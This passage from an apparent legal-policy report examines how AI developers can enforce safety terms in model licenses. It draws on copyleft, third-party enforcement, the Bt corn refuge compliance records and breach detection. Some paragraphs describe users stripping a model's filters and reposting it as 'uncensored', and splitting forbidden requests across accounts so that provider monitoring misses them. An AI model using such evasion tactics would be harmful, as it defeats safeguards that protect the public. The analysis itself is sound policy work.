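Supporters of open source object on principle to restrictions on use. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licenses, forbids discrimination against people, groups or fields of endeavor. The free software movement also insists on the freedom to run a program for any purpose. By these standards, a model released under a RAIL isn't open source, even if anyone can download it for free.

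There are practical reasons for these rules. A developer who combines dozens of open-source components doesn't have to check dozens of lists of banned uses. Contractor and colleagues also cite research showing that permissive licenses attract more contributions and might lead people to abandon competing projects with stricter licenses.

Defenders of RAILs mostly accept that the licenses aren't open source, but reply that the alternative may be no release at all. McDuff and colleagues argue in the 2024 study that a developer who can't afford a custom agreement often has to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and keeping it private. OpenAI, for example, initially released only a much smaller version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. A restricted release would have given researchers more to work with.

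This is a good reply when the restrictions persuade a developer to publish. It is weaker when a similar model is available without restrictions, because anyone planning misuse can download that one. The restrictions then mostly affect people who read licenses. Contractor and colleagues expect companies to obey them even without a lawsuit, because company lawyers check licenses before staff can use the software. But those lawyers may prefer a model under the MIT license, which bans no uses.

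Mitchell also thinks a credible legal threat can deter people, at least those who can be found and held to account. But the gaps in OpenRAIL-M make Mitchell wonder how much its drafters wanted to fight abuse and how much they wanted to express concern about it. A developer who only wants to feel better about releasing a model has little reason to fix those gaps.

### Developers are dropping safety terms

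Several large developers now release models without use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released its next major model, R1, under the MIT license. NVIDIA's page for *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also lists the MIT license. McDuff and colleagues (2025) name Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as prominent model families with open-source licenses and no use restrictions. Microsoft instead gives its advice on high-risk uses in Phi's documentation.

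Some developers have switched licenses more than once. Stable Diffusion, for example, started under a RAIL, moved to an open-source license and then went back to a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues think developers care about how people use their models but worry about the uncertainty that use restrictions create, especially because no court has tested them.

NVIDIA's guardrail term didn't last long. The company's June 2024 license did not yet include it among the conditions for use (NVIDIA, 2024). The strict version was in force by April 2025, and the softer one followed in October. That December, NVIDIA published a license for its Nemotron models without a guardrail term. A new general agreement in April 2026 also left it out, along with the earlier requirement to follow the company's AI ethics terms (NVIDIA, 2026).

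Both newer licenses are irrevocable, except that a user who sues anyone for copyright or patent infringement over the model loses the right to use it. NVIDIA therefore kept this penalty but dropped the one for removing the model's guardrails.

NVIDIA has since moved to OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's permissive license for AI models, and released *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) under version 1.1 in August. The Linux Foundation promotes OpenMDW partly as an alternative to custom licenses that limit use. Dolan submitted it to the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf, also in August (*For Approval*, 2026). If the initiative approves it, developers will have an official open-source license designed for AI models, which could make use restrictions even less attractive.

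Some licenses still include safety terms. The NVIDIA Community Model License, which is separate from the company's main open licenses, bans bypassing guardrails. Black Forest Labs requires filtering or review for its FLUX.2 models, aimed at unlawful and infringing images. Such images could also create legal trouble for the company. Developers may be more willing to keep a safety term when it protects them as well as the public.

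## Binding later users who never dealt with the developer

In the worked case, the second user got the model from the first user's repost and never agreed to anything with the developer. If a safety term can't bind this person, a single careless or hostile user can make it ineffective by sharing the model.

### Why a contract doesn't follow the model

Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract privity. Someone who isn't a party normally owes nothing under the contract, even if they know about it. If the developer emailed its license to the second user, that user could read it, decline it and keep running the model. The developer could try suing for interference with its contract, but it would have to show that the second user knew about the contract and deliberately caused the breach. That would probably be hard, because the second user arrived after the first user had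 broken the license.

A restriction that a seller places on land, such as a ban on factories, can bind every later owner, who can find it in public land records before buying. Most goods have no such records, and courts have long disliked restrictions on goods that bind later owners. In *Lexmark*, the toner-cartridge case, the Supreme Court gave the example of a shop that restores and resells used cars. The shop's business would suffer if the makers of a car's thousands of parts could restrict resale and sue the shop.

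Attaching a notice to goods doesn't by itself bind later buyers. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher printed a notice in a novel saying that selling it for less than a dollar would infringe copyright. Macy's department store sold it for 89 cents. The Supreme Court held that copyright didn't let the publisher set the resale price for a store that had made no agreement with it. A license file in a model's folder has the same weakness, unless the later user wants to do something that requires the developer's permission.

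A developer can try to extend its contract with a flow-down clause, which obliges each recipient to impose the same terms on the next one. RAILs work partly this way. But if one person leaves out the terms, nobody who gets the model from that person has agreed to them. If people kept the terms 90 percent of the time when passing a model on, about 59 percent of copies would still carry them after five handovers. Even if nobody drops the terms, the last user's promise may be to the supplier of that copy rather than to the developer, and the supplier may not care whether the user keeps it.

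### How copyleft reaches later users

Copyleft is licensing in which copies and modified versions must carry the same license. It doesn't need an unbroken chain of contracts. Version 2 of the GPL, which covers the Linux operating system's core, works as follows:

1. The copyright owner publishes a program under the license. Anyone may run it.
2. Anyone who wants to copy, modify or share the program needs the owner's permission. The license gives it on certain conditions, such as providing the source code and keeping the same license.
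3. Each new recipient automatically gets a license from the original owner, not from the person who passed the program on.
4. Anyone who shares the program in breach of the conditions loses their license. People who received copies from them keep their own licenses as long as they comply.

Reposting a GPL program under the MIT license doesn't give the next user permission to copy it on MIT terms, though they can still accept the GPL and follow its conditions. Relying on the MIT label in good faith may reduce the damages, but it isn't a defense to infringement.

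A safety license could use the same mechanism by replacing the duty to share source code with a duty to include the filter. The developer would license every recipient directly, and anyone who shared the model without its filter would lose their license.

This design has a gap when people run software as an online service. Under the ordinary GPL, a company can modify a program and run it on its own servers without sharing the code, because it hasn't distributed anything. The Affero GPL, a variant, requires the company to offer the source code to people who use the modified program over a network. A safety license would need a similar term, because the second user may well sell access to the model without distributing the weights.

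Copyleft binds people only if they need the owner's permission. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, and conclude that without it a copyleft license becomes "relatively meaningless". A patent on how the model runs could take copyright's place if the developer gave each recipient a license that ended when they removed the filter.

### Who can sue whom in the worked case

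The developer's claims depend on which rights it has:

| Developer's right | Claim against the first user | Claim against the second user |
|---|---|---|
| Contract only | Breach of contract, if the first user agreed to the license | None |
| Copyright in the weights | Infringement, if the filter duty is a condition; also breach of any contract | Infringement for copying the repost, even in good faith |
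| Patent on how the model runs | Infringement, if the patent license depends on keeping the filter | Infringement for running the model, even in good faith, unless the developer's release exhausted the patent |

In the United States, most open-weight models probably fall in the first row. In that case, the developer can sue only the first user, who may be anonymous or have no money, while the second user sells a product built on the unfiltered model.

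If the developer does have a copyright or patent, the second user may want compensation from the first user for the misleading license. They probably won't get much, because the MIT license disclaims all warranties, including any promise that the material doesn't infringe someone else's rights. A company that builds on a reposted model should therefore check where the model came from, even if its license looks permissive.

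A developer without a strong intellectual property right can still give later users a reason to deal with it directly, for example by offering updates and technical support only to people who accept its terms. This might attract an established company, but someone who wants the model because it has no filter would have little reason to accept.

### How often license terms disappear

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to licenses when people build software on AI models. They collected records of about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets from Hugging Face. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, and checked that the code ran the model to exclude programs that only mentioned it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 models.

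By the rules Jewitt and colleagues applied, 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's license. About 85 percent of these violations involved a project with a permissive license that used a model with an AI-specific license, the category that includes use restrictions. Only 0.4 percent of projects kept the terms of an AI-specific license, compared with 25.3 percent for copyleft licenses. Jewitt and colleagues also found violations one step earlier, in 17.5 percent of 79,667 links between a licensed dataset and a model trained on it.

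The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that software using a model with an AI-specific license must include the model's license terms, even if the software's own code has a different license. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were designed for conventional software, the violation rate was 3.2 percent.

The researchers' rule may be too strict for many of these projects. A program can contain just the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. In that case, its author hasn't distributed the model and may have no duty to pass on the terms. The figure is therefore better evidence that the software's users don't see the model's license than that a third of projects are breaking the law.

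Much of the loss seems to come from carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that recommends compatible licenses, and it found a solution for 86.4 percent of the violations between models and software. A website that checked licenses before publication could probably prevent many of these violations, though it wouldn't stop someone who removed the terms on purpose.

The study didn't track whether the first users, who modify a model, carry its license over to their modified versions. People may keep the terms more often at that step, as many who modified Stable Diffusion apparently did.

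### Training a new model on the old one's answers

People can also get much of a model's ability without copying its weights. They ask the model many questions, save the answers and train another model to imitate them, a process called distillation. Henderson and Lemley cite Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 by training Meta's Llama on about 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

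Distillation can involve two people, only one of whom has agreed to the developer's license. The first accepts the terms, collects the model's answers and posts them online. The second trains a new model on those answers. Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms don't "run with" a model's output, so the developer has no contract claim against the second person.

Copyleft doesn't help much either. The new model has its own weights, so even a copyright in the old weights probably wouldn't cover it. The clause in BLOOM's license about models trained on its output binds only people who accepted the license. The new model also lacks the old one's filter. A patent could still apply if the new model used the patented technique.

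*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending copyleft from training data to the generative models trained on it. The owner of a valuable dataset could then attach terms to those models. But this works only if training requires the owner's permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court held that training a model on books was a highly transformative fair use, which needs no permission. Such a license on another model's answers would have an even weaker basis, since probably nobody owns a copyright in most of them.

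### A viral license for safety

In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, Vendrov and Kozak suggested using the GPL's mechanism to spread safety practices. Anyone who built on a developer's code or trained model would have to publish the result under the same license or a stricter one. The license could also require an outside audit, testing against deliberate attacks, or a review by an independent safety researcher before release. Because AI research builds heavily on shared code and models, they hoped the license would reach whoever built the first artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.

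One commenter thought the GPL's history suggested the opposite, because large companies carefully avoid GPL software and write their own replacements. They could do the same with AI, since they have more data and engineers than anyone else. Someone replied that companies fear the GPL because it can stop them from keeping their software proprietary, whereas most of the proposed safety terms would add only a small burden. The commenter largely accepted this.

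The reply is persuasive for audits and testing but not for the duty to publish. A company that keeps its weights secret would probably find that duty as threatening as the GPL. The duty might also force someone to release a model that is too dangerous to release. A safety license would do better to require people to pass on its terms if they share the model, without requiring them to share it.

Vendrov and Kozak also considered requiring everyone to follow the newest version of the license, since many useful safety measures don't exist yet. They worried that this would discourage adoption, and it probably would, because a company would be letting someone else rewrite its duties after it had built a product on the model. Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad safety principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to apply.

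Companies accept copyleft when the software would be too expensive to replace. Television makers use Linux despite the GPL because writing their own operating system would cost far more than complying. Companies would accept a viral safety license only if it covered something equally hard to replace, and few open-weight models currently are.

### One enforcer for everyone's licenses

Spreading a safety term widely doesn't ensure that anyone will enforce it. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), which combines copyleft with a body that would enforce everyone's licenses. As *How to troll for good* explains, the plan borrows from patent trolls, companies that buy patents to make money from lawsuits.

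Schmit and Wagner's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023) describes a plan in which developers would share models and datasets on ethical conditions, such as labeling deepfakes, disclosing risks and reporting bias. The developers would all give their enforcement powers to one quasi-governmental body, which could fine violators, issue guidance, recall harmful models and encourage whistleblowers.

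The plan addresses a weakness of private licensing. A developer pays the full cost of suing someone who misuses its model, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A shared enforcer could be dedicated to this work and learn from each case.

But the body could enforce only rights that the developers themselves had. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the body would have no copyright claim against the second user, however many developers' licenses it combined. Developers would also have to give up more than the right to sue, because under US law only the owner of an exclusive right under a copyright can sue for infringement. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit held that Righthaven, a company that tried to enforce newspaper copyrights, had no right to sue because the newspapers had kept control of the articles.

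A CAITE member would therefore have to transfer something substantial, such as the exclusive right to distribute its model. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, has persuaded many volunteers to assign it their copyrights, but a company whose model is its main product would be much harder to persuade.

A private owner also can't fine people who never agreed to its terms, though it can sue them for damages or negotiate a settlement. Schmit and Wagner say the enforcement body could adapt quickly because it wouldn't rely on traditional laws. But its power over these people would come from copyright law, and it would need new legislation to fine them.

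The paper predicts that adoption will build on itself, because companies that stay out lose access to more shared models and data as more developers join. This could work for a large collection, but the first members would accept restrictions for little in return, and companies that refused to join could use permissively licensed models instead. A commenter on *How to troll for good* feared that the enforcer would only kill startups, because the largest companies could withstand it.

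The body's source of income would affect whom it pursued. If it relied on fines, it would have an incentive to go after companies that could pay and violations that were easy to prove, such as a missing label on a video. Pursuing someone building a weapon in secret would be expensive and unprofitable. Membership fees would reduce this problem but give developers another reason not to join.

It is also unclear who should run the body. Schmit and Wagner want people affected by AI to help decide the standards, but they say the body would be accountable to AI developers, who are among the people it would police. They leave its membership and location open. A board appointed by elected governments would be more legitimate but slower to set up.

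A more modest suggestion in the CAITE proposal is that regulators could consider compliance with CAITE when deciding whether to take action against a company. This seems more realistic, and it would give developers a reason to comply even if the license turned out to be unenforceable.

### Letting recipients and victims enforce the terms

A license could also let other people sue without transferring anything to a central body. Contract law sometimes allows this through third-party beneficiaries, who are people outside a contract who can enforce it because the parties meant to benefit them.

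The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a nonprofit, is testing this idea in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. In 2018 SFC bought a Vizio television that ran Linux and other GPL software. It asked for the source code, considered Vizio's response inadequate and sued in 2021. SFC sued as a buyer rather than as a copyright owner, arguing that buyers can enforce the promise Vizio made when it accepted the GPL.

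California law uses a three-part test to decide whether an outsider can sue to enforce a contract. The outsider must actually benefit from the contract, and providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties. Letting the outsider sue must also fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the last part, arguing that the software's owners could sue for themselves and that SFC's theory could lead to tens of thousands of lawsuits.

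In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Vizio, Inc.* (2023), the Orange County Superior Court refused to end the case before trial. It reasoned that the copyright owners had no economic incentive to enforce the duty to share source code, because they would pay for the lawsuit while other people got the code, and that the GPL expressly mentions giving source code to "any third party". Copyright law didn't preempt the claim, since Software Freedom Conservancy wanted Vizio to hand over code, which is not a remedy under copyright law.

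The court drew on *Versata v. Ameriprise* (2014), in which a software company sued its customer and the customer accused it of breaking the GPL. The GPL code belonged to a third company, but the Texas court held that copyright law didn't preempt the customer's claim. Both decisions treat a duty to disclose source code as an obligation beyond those copyright law imposes. The same reasoning would help a claim to enforce a duty to report safety incidents avoid preemption.

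Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) hasn't yet established that buyers can sue. The judge's tentative ruling rejected the third-party argument, mainly on procedural grounds. SFC's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reported that the judge was inclined to accept a different argument, that Vizio had made a direct contract with SFC when an SFC employee requested the code. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), the court decided in February 2026 that both arguments had to go to trial because the facts were in dispute. The trial was due in August, but SFC's case page now lists it for late 2026.

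A win for SFC would be of limited help to safety licensing. The GPL requires distributors to offer source code to people who receive the software, so those people are easy to identify as its intended beneficiaries. A license's weapons ban benefits potential victims, who could be anyone, and a court might decide that the parties did not expect all of them to be able to sue. The developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the license who may enforce each term.

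Victims could make better plaintiffs than the developer. Baker Botts notes that SFC may struggle to prove financial harm because it wants to promote open source, not recover money. A developer that gives its model away would have a similar problem. Someone who lost money or was injured because of an unfiltered model would have a loss a court could measure.

But third-party rights only let more people sue the users who agreed to the license. A victim could enforce the filter duty against the first user. The second user still wouldn't be a party to the contract, so neither the victim nor the developer would have a claim against them under it.

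SFC's direct-contract argument could matter more here. According to SFC, a menu on Vizio's televisions offered the source code on request, and an SFC employee accepted the offer. Similarly, if the second user promised customers that the product would block dangerous requests, those customers might have a contract claim when it didn't. That claim wouldn't depend on the developer's license or on who owned the weights, but the second user could avoid it by not making that promise.

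## Detecting breaches: Bt corn and AI models

Nobody can sue over a breach they don't know about, so someone has to check whether people follow a safety term. US seed companies have checked on farmers who grow Bt corn, a genetically modified crop, since the early 2000s. Their contracts require farmers to follow a planting rule that costs them money and mostly benefits other people. Safety filters often put companies that run AI models in the same position.

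### Why farmers have to plant a refuge

Bt corn contains a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to certain pests, such as the European corn borer. Farmers who grow it can spray less insecticide. But a few insects survive the poison, and if they breed with one another, resistance can spread until the corn no longer kills the pests.

A refuge, an area of ordinary corn near the Bt corn, slows this process. Insects in the refuge never encounter the poison, so most of them stay vulnerable to it. *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard, and Grower Compliance with Bt Corn Refuge* (Mitchell and Hurley, 2006) describes a design in which these insects outnumber the resistant survivors 500 to one. Nearly every survivor then mates with a vulnerable insect, and the Bt corn kills most of their offspring.

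The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates Bt corn as a pesticide, usually set the refuge at 20 percent of a farmer's corn, or 50 percent in cotton-growing areas, where some of the same insects also feed on Bt cotton. For corn that targets the corn borer, the refuge had to be within half a mile of the Bt field.

A farmer who doesn't plant the refuge earns more in the short run, but resistance harms everyone who grows the crop later. Mitchell and Hurley call this a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each bears only a small part of the damage.

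### The grower agreement and the checks

The EPA could set terms for the companies that registered Bt corn but couldn't enforce the refuge rule against farmers, so it made the companies enforce the rule by contract. Everyone who buys the seed must sign a purchase contract or license (the grower agreement) that obliges them to plant the refuge.

EPA's *Terms and Conditions for Bt Corn Registrations* (2010) shows how much paperwork this involves. The seed company Syngenta had to keep its agreements with farmers for three years, report how much of its seed went to people who had signed, and get farmers to reaffirm their promise every year. Seed dealers who didn't tell farmers about the refuge could lose the right to sell the product. Stanford's recombinant DNA license had no comparable system.

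The companies check compliance in two ways. An outside firm surveys a sample of farmers anonymously each year, which gives an estimate of how many break the rule but doesn't identify them. The companies also arrange visits to individual farms to inspect the planting. These visits can identify violators, as can tips from other people, which the companies have to investigate.

A farmer who breaks the rule gets a warning letter, more instruction and another visit the next year. If the company finds serious violations two years in a row, it refuses to sell the farmer its Bt corn the following year.

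### What the companies found

The companies' reports weren't easy for outsiders to get. Jaffe (2009), in *Complacency on the Farm*, used copies that the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The longest series covers corn that targets the corn borer:

| Year | Survey: refuge large enough | Survey: refuge close enough | Farm visits: both |
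|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 92% | 93% | – |
| 2004 | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| 2005 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| 2006 | 89% | 96% | 96% |
| 2007 | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| 2008 | 78% | 88% | 86% |

Compliance in the surveys fell most sharply in 2007, when the companies replaced telephone interviews with an internet survey. They considered the new survey reliable but couldn't rule out that the switch caused some of the drop. Compliance also fell in the farm visits, which the switch didn't affect, so at least part of the decline was probably real.

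Compliance was lower for newer kinds of Bt corn. In 2008, only 63 percent of surveyed farmers growing corn that targets rootworm had a refuge close enough to it, though just 103 farmers answered. For corn that targets both pests, the figure was 66 percent. These products had different distance rules, and the companies thought farmers might have mixed up the rules.

Jaffe also estimated how many acres were out of compliance. In 2005, farmers grew 28.62 million acres of Bt corn, and 8 percent of those surveyed had too small a refuge, which gives 2.29 million acres. In 2008, they grew about 49 million acres, and Jaffe put the violation rate at 27 percent, which gives 13.23 million acres, or about one in seven acres of US corn.

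These two estimates aren't fully comparable. The 2005 rate covers only corn-borer products and the size rule, while the 2008 rate is an average for the distance rule across all three kinds of Bt corn. Using the corn-borer size figure for both years would give about 10.8 million acres in 2008. Both estimates also assume that the share of farmers breaking the rule equals the share of land on which it is broken.

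The 2005 estimate may also be too low. Mitchell and Hurley report an analysis of 2002 government crop data, which found that farms with too small a refuge grew 4.21 million acres of Bt corn in ten states alone. That is nearly twice Jaffe's national estimate for 2005, even though farmers grew less Bt corn in 2002. Compliance may therefore have been poor from the start and deteriorated less than the sixfold increase suggests.

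### Why company-run checks can overstate compliance

In 2008, the visitors found that 86 percent of farms with Bt corn that targets corn borers met both rules. In the anonymous survey, only 78 percent of farmers met the size rule, whether or not they met the other rule. The visits should have produced the lower figure, because a farm had to meet both rules to pass.

Jaffe's explanation is that the companies were inspecting their own customers. The inspectors were company employees, seed dealers or other agents, who had a reason to give farmers the benefit of the doubt. The companies also chose which farms to visit and didn't publish their method, so the farms weren't a random sample.

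The survey had its own weaknesses. Farmers could lie, and the companies reported the size and distance results separately, so a farmer who broke one rule still counted as compliant with the other. The survey also left out farms with less than 200 acres of corn. In the 2002 government data, 34 percent of the smaller farms that grew Bt corn had too small a refuge, compared with 13 percent of the larger ones.

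The definition of compliance can also raise the reported rate. In Spain, 97.6 percent of surveyed farmers complied with the refuge rule in 2021. According to *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, that figure includes farmers who planted no refuge because they grew less than five hectares of Bt corn. The European Food Safety Authority thinks the rule should still apply to them if the Bt corn in their area totals more than five hectares.

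The US companies kept their definition of a "significant" violation secret. They argued that farmers who knew the definition would keep their violations just small enough to avoid consequences. The concern is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the companies were too lenient.

The companies found 541 significant violations from 2003 to 2007 and reported cutting off only three farmers. They said all the other first-time violators had corrected the problem by the next year. If so, a warning was usually enough to get a farmer to comply by then. But these farmers knew the company would come back that year, so their compliance is weak evidence of what they did later.

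### When it pays to comply

Economists can describe a licensee's choice with a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the licensor catches a violation, *F* the penalty and *C* the cost of complying. A licensee who cares only about money complies when:

*p* × *F* ≥ *C*

Mitchell and Hurley build a version of this rule into a model of Bt corn. In the model, a farmer compares the profit from planting a refuge with the profit from planting only Bt corn and risking a fine.

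As an invented example, suppose a farmer has 1,000 acres, and Bt corn earns $15 an acre more than ordinary corn after paying for the seed. A 20 percent refuge costs the farmer the extra profit on 200 acres, or $3,000 a year. A one-year ban on Bt corn would cost at most $15,000, the extra profit on the whole farm. The company would therefore have to catch at least 20 percent of violators to make compliance worthwhile.

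The required detection rate equals the refuge share, whatever the farm's size or profit per acre, because a 20 percent refuge costs the farmer the extra profit on a fifth of the land and a ban costs the extra profit on all of it. With a 50 percent refuge, the company would have to catch half of all violators. Mitchell and Hurley's model uses an inspection rate of about 4 percent, based on seed corn certification. At that rate, the expected cost of a ban in the example is $600, and a fine would have to be $75,000 for its expected cost to equal the cost of the refuge.

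The actual penalty was weaker than in this example, because the ban required serious violations two years in a row. A farmer could skip the refuge until caught, plant it for a year and then skip it again. Mitchell and Hurley also doubted that the companies could enforce a ban, because the companies had licensed their technology to many other seed sellers.

Given these numbers, the rule predicts that almost no farmers would plant a refuge, yet most did. Some probably wanted to keep their word or protect the crop, and others may have overestimated the risk of an inspection. The rule is therefore better at predicting the behavior of the least cooperative licensees, who may matter most when the licensed product is a dangerous AI model.

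Mitchell and Hurley considered replacing the ban with fines. In several versions of the model, a company that could keep all the fines earned the most by almost giving the seed away and fining the 60 to 70 percent of buyers who cheated. They therefore recommend capping the company's income from fines, for example at the amount it spends on inspections. If a shared enforcer of AI licenses were funded by fines, it would need a similar cap.

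### Outside inspectors and refuge in the bag

In 2010, the EPA responded to the falling compliance figures with stricter terms. Syngenta had to hire outside inspectors for all first visits and for visits to violators the following year. About two-thirds of the visits had to be in regions where resistance was most likely. The company also had to use its sales records to look for farmers who had bought Bt seed but little or no ordinary seed. A farmer with two serious violations within five years would lose access, even if they had complied in between.

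Sales records are a cheap way to find likely violators, because a farmer with no recorded purchase of ordinary seed probably didn't plant any. The records aren't conclusive, since the farmer may have bought ordinary seed from another company.

According to a corn growers' association release published by Ag Proud, the share of surveyed farmers who planted no refuge fell from 16 percent in 2011 to less than 10 percent in 2012. Better inspections may not explain the drop, because 2012 was the first year the survey included seed mixes.

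A seed mix contains Bt seed and ordinary seed in the same bag, so any farmer who plants it also plants a refuge. There is no separate field to inspect, and the farmer has little to gain from cheating. Farmers liked the convenience, and AgWeb's *Refuge on the Rise* reports that the share of farmers planting only seed mixes rose from 18 percent in 2013 to 47 percent in 2014.

But seed mixes work poorly in the South. EPA (2018) explains that the Bt plants in a mixed field pollinate the ordinary ones, so many kernels on the ordinary plants contain some poison. An insect that feeds on the ears may get a dose that kills vulnerable insects but spares partly resistant ones, which is the opposite of what a refuge should do. Southern farmers who use a seed mix therefore still have to plant a separate refuge.

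The share of surveyed southern farmers who planted a large enough refuge fell from 42 percent in 2011 to 19 percent in 2017. In the northern Corn Belt, the share was 68 to 73 percent. The EPA thinks the spread of seed mixes contributed to the decline, along with the larger refuge requirement and a shortage of good ordinary seed. Education alone seems unlikely to fix this. In a North Carolina survey cited by the EPA, telling farmers why refuges matter didn't make them more willing to plant one.

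In 2020, the EPA proposed much tougher enforcement. *How to Save Bt* (Unglesbee, 2020) reports that companies would have had to visit every farm that bought corn requiring a separate refuge. In the cotton states, a farmer who ignored the requirement for one year would have lost access to the company's Bt corn for two. If every farm were inspected, even a one-year ban would easily satisfy the incentive rule. The EPA's revised proposal of 2021 called only for "enhanced" monitoring in the cotton states, according to K-State Agronomy's *EPA proposes changes to address Bt resistance in corn ear pests*.

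Enforcement is still weak, according to NC State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (2026). Dominic Reisig and Katherine Dentzman, who study the problem, argue that regulators blame farmers too much. Seed companies have little incentive to sell refuge seed, and farmers struggle to find high-yielding ordinary corn. A newer EPA proposal would make farmers buy refuge seed together with their Bt seed, so they would have less reason to skip the refuge, having already paid for the seed. Reisig considers the proposal an improvement but thinks it still puts too much of the burden on farmers.

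India shows what can happen without inspections. It required refuges for Bt cotton but, unlike the United States and Australia, didn't make audits a condition of approving the crop. *Governing evolution* reports that few farmers complied and that pink bollworm, a major cotton pest, quickly became resistant. But India has so many cotton farmers that effective audits would have been difficult.

### An AI example

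Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a model whose license requires a safety filter. The filter costs the company $200,000 a year in computing and lost customers, and the license sets damages of $1 million for running the model without it. (These numbers are also invented.) The company has a financial reason to comply if the licensor has at least a 20 percent chance of catching a breach.

If the company is a known customer that has agreed to inspections, that chance might be 30 percent. The expected penalty is then $300,000, so the filter is worth keeping. If the company downloaded the model anonymously, the chance might be 2 percent, and the expected penalty is only $20,000. The licensor would need damages of $10 million to make up for the lower chance of detection. But the licensor can't simply raise the figure, because US courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss it could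 reasonably have expected.

Losing access can be a strong penalty for a farmer, who needs new seed every season. It is also a strong penalty for a business that depends on a hosted model. But someone who has already downloaded a model's weights would lose access only to future versions.

### What an AI licensor can see

A company can monitor use most closely when it runs a model on its own servers, because every request and answer passes through its system. It can scan them for signs of misuse and connect them to an account. The filter also runs on those servers, where customers can't remove it. As with the seed mix, the customer gets the product and the safeguard together.

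Monitoring a hosted service still has limits. The company may have promised some customers not to store or review their conversations. It usually can't see what a user does with an answer, so it may not be able to tell a novelist from a fraudster who asks for the same letter. A careful user can also split a forbidden project among several accounts or services so no single request looks suspicious.

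An enterprise customer may run the model on its own servers or in a private cloud. The licensor then knows who the customer is but may not see any of the requests, so it is in much the same position as a seed company. The licensor can write inspections into the contract, but the customer may not want to hand over confidential conversations. An outside inspector could partly solve this by examining the records under a duty of secrecy and telling the licensor only whether the filter was working.

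Jaffe proposed that each corn farmer certify compliance every year and submit a map of the fields and receipts for the ordinary seed. The licensor could also require each AI customer to certify that its filter was on and submit its settings and a summary of blocked requests. Some customers would lie, but a false certificate would make it harder for them to claim later that they had misunderstood the rule.

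A safety filter is harder to inspect than a refuge because a customer can switch it on for the inspection and off again an hour later, whereas corn stays in the field for months. Unannounced tests would work better. If the customer offers its product to the public, the licensor can open an ordinary account and send requests that the filter should block. The licensor also has the same conflict of interest as the seed companies, since it could lose a paying customer by inspecting strictly.

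Once someone downloads the weights, the licensor may know which account accepted the license, but it receives no information when the model runs on someone else's computer. To detect breaches, it has to rely on tips and public traces, such as reposted copies and products that advertise the model.

In the worked case, the developer could probably find the first user's repost, because people who remove a model's safeguards often share the result openly and label it "uncensored" so that others can find it. The developer could compare the posted weights with its own and see that the license had changed, but it might still not know who was behind the account.

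The second user's product would be harder to trace because the developer might see only its answers. From these, the developer could tell that the product has no filter but not which model it uses. The developer could train its model to give an unusual response to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on suspicious products. This would help only if the model still gave that response after other people had trained it further.

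A developer can therefore most easily detect breaches of the filter duty, but mainly when someone shares the model or sells access to it. If a user designs a weapon in private or doesn't report an incident, the developer will probably find out only from the police or the news, if at all.

### Measuring compliance with AI licenses

McDuff and colleagues argued in a 2025 study that developers urgently need tools to track both the adoption of responsible-use licenses and adherence to them. So far, researchers have made much more progress on adoption. Counting the models on Hugging Face that carry a RAIL, like counting signed grower agreements, doesn't show whether anyone follows the terms.

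Some kinds of compliance would be fairly easy to track. Software could follow the links between original models and modified versions and flag any version whose license had lost the original restrictions. It could also test whether a modified model still refused dangerous requests. But counting the models without safeguards would overstate the number of breaches, because many licenses, such as Apache 2.0, don't forbid removing safeguards. The software would have to check each modified model against the original model's license.

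Software that examines published models can't measure how people use them in private. An anonymous survey could give a rough estimate, as it did for corn, and would cost far less than inspections. It would probably be most informative about ordinary businesses that misunderstand their license or find a filter inconvenient. People who use a model for serious crimes would have little reason to answer, especially honestly.

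## Acting against a breach: remedies and disputes so far

A licensor that detects a breach can close the user's account, ask a website to remove a reposted model, end the license, or sue for an injunction or damages. Closing an account can take minutes, while a lawsuit can take years, but a developer gives up this faster remedy when it publishes a model's weights.

### Closing accounts and removing reposts

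A company that hosts its own model can suspend a customer without first proving a breach in court. It only needs enough evidence to satisfy itself, as OpenAI did when it closed the account behind the Dean Phillips chatbot. The user can open another account under a different name, but returning this way carries more legal risk than breaking a usage rule. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures violated federal computer-misuse law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Henderson and Lemley also expect developers to do better in court against people who get around a login.

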